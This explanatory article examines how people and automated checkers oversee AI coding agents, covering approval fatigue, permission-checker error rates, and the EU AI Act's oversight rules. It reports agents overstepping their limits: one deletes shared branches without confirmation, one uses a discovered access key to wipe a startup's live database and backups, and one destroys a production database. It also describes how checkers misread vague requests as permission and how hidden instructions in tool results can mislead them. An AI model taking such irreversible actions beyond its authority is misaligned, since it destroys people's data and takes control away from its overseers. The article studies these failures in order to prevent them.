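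Expertise made a larger difference to the outcome. The researchers counted a session as a verified success when there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, that the person had achieved their goal. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

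These results suggest that people supervise better when they understand the problem, even if they can't write the code. But the expertise ratings and the outcomes come from the same conversations. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which would lower the user's rating. Some of the apparent benefit of expertise could therefore come from the outcome affecting the rating.

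### Does Claude pause more often than people interrupt it?

Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in *SWE-chat*, where agents asked questions in about 3% of turns and people interrupted them in 4.5%.

The interruption rates are fairly close, at 5% to 9% in one study and 4.5% in the other. The studies differ mainly in how often the agent pauses, and they probably don't count the same thing. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and group the agent's reasons for stopping, which included offering a choice of approaches (35%), getting test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying vague requests (13%) and asking for approval (11%).

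*SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a question with a set of options. Its logs contain 8,601 of these calls and about 229,000 user messages, or 3.8 calls per 100 messages. That is close to the reported 3% clarification rate, so the rate may count only these calls and leave out questions that Claude wrote at the end of a reply. If it does, and such questions ended just another 1.5% of turns, Claude would pause as often as it is interrupted.

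The tasks differ as well. Anthropic compared the two rates among tasks of similar complexity, while *SWE-chat* gives a single rate for all turns. The median turn in *SWE-chat* took 20 seconds, less than half the median in Anthropic's data, and many of the messages were questions about existing code or routine version-control work, which leave little to clarify. The users were early adopters who published their logs. Most of their sessions took place after Anthropic's study ended, so they often used newer models.

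With so many differences, the two results don't necessarily conflict. Applying the same definition of a pause to both sets of sessions would show whether they do.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

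Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, a higher rate than for permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also contain more to disagree with. A plan covers what to do, which people mostly decide themselves, while a permission request usually covers a single command, and people leave most of those choices to the agent.

To measure how often people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

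Auto mode would have allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. Using both safeguards would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Fatigue explains only part of this result. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they missed most of them even at the start. Some may not have understood what the command would do. They also had little reason to worry, since the project was not theirs. Developers working on their own systems might do better, so the 86% miss rate may not hold in ordinary work. The test is stronger evidence that attention declines over a session.

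Unclear approval requests are a problem even for attentive users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains.

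Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check their agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A code review would not reveal that an agent had read a password file or deleted something while it worked.

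Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This suggests that warnings alone won't get people to review actions closely. It doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own behavior.

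### Programs that check permissions

If people approve almost everything, a program can take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. A second model checks the rest. It first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, and if that decision is to block, it reasons through the case again. If this model blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the person has to take over.

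OpenAI's automatic checker for Codex reviews actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a closed-off area in which it can act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. The checker approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the person in three. With manual approval, the person would have had to decide all 720.

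These checkers can err by approving an action the user didn't authorize or by blocking one the user did. The table gives both error rates from the companies' own tests and from an outside test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Checker and test | Unwanted actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
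| Claude Code, Anthropic's records of real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's planted commands | 11% | – |
| Codex, OpenAI's artificial cases and real internal use | 9.7% | At most 0.9% |
| Claude Code, outside test | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, outside test | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, outside test | 80% | 31% |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's history.

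The outside results are much worse mainly because that test covers a different problem. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the actions in the outside test looked routine but affected the wrong thing. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the user's authority, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

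When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which files, jobs or services the agent could change, the checkers did much better on the same actions. Claude Code's checker approved 8% of the unwanted actions, Qwen Code's approved 20%, and Codex's approved 20% to 26%. All three blocked 2% or 3% of the legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model without adding this sentence did not reliably help.

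The extra sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 new runs with it, none of the three agents proposed an action outside its authority, so the checkers had nothing to catch. But the researchers wrote each sentence from the answer key, so it was always complete, whereas a user may leave out a limit. For example, if Ruth tells her agent to "cancel the old bookings" in an account she shares with colleagues, she may not think to add "only mine".

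A clear rule also doesn't help if the checker can't determine what an action affects. Claude Code's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the agent's tools, where an attacker could hide instructions. So it may have to judge a command to cancel job 4817 without information about whose job it is. Using a common procedure with several models, Yang and colleagues found that adding tool results cut the share of wrongly approved job cancellations from 60% to 4%, as long as the rule was explicit. Designers have to weigh this benefit against the risk of exposing the checker to hidden instructions.

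Codex's checker had a different weakness. It gives each action one rating for how well the user has authorized it and another for how risky it is. Even with the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. Ruth would have the same problem if she told her agent not to book a room and a checker let it book the room anyway because cancellation was free.

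The programmer Simon Willison, in a comment also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through hidden instructions, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

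### Two destructive actions

In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The agent should have asked the user to confirm before it deleted the branches, because the deletion was irreversible. It already had the list of branches, so showing it to the user and asking would have taken seconds. Anthropic says auto mode is designed to block a deletion like this.

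The second incident happened at a startup called PocketOS in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus, was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent used the key to reach the live database and deleted it and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

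Nobody can rely on monitoring to stop something that takes nine seconds. A person who glanced at the screen once a minute would have a 15% chance of looking during that time, and would then have to understand what was happening and press Stop. An approval request might have worked if someone had read it. But the company's systems lacked the most important safeguards. The agent should not have had access to a key that could delete live data, and the backups should have been stored where that key couldn't reach them. These limits would have worked whatever the model decided and however closely anyone was watching.

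A similar loss followed in July. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted access.

### Should the law require human oversight?

In its February study, Anthropic argues against laws that prescribe particular forms of supervision. It says a rule that people must approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

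The test with planted commands supports the case against requiring approval for every action, since people who approve almost everything provide little protection. It doesn't show that monitoring works better. Anthropic knows how often experienced users interrupt, but not how many harmful actions they miss. Monitoring also comes too late for some irreversible actions, as it would have at PocketOS. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that let agents run with fewer interruptions, because it sells the product.

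Its evidence also comes mostly from developers who supervise their own work and can test the result. Often, the person at risk is not the one supervising the agent. If a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, it saves money by checking less, while the applicants are harmed by the agent's mistakes and cannot stop it. The strongest reason for a legal duty of oversight is that a company may supervise too little when the harm falls on other people.

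Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and essential services. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

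The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so it is closer to Anthropic's position than the debate might suggest. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most coding agents, and an agent that plans Ruth's holiday, would fall outside the high-risk category.

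Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

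Once the rules apply, a company could try to satisfy them with an approval button that its staff press without reading what they are approving. A regulator could check for this by asking the company to plant errors, as Anthropic did, and report how many its reviewers caught, how quickly, and whether they did worse toward the end of a shift.
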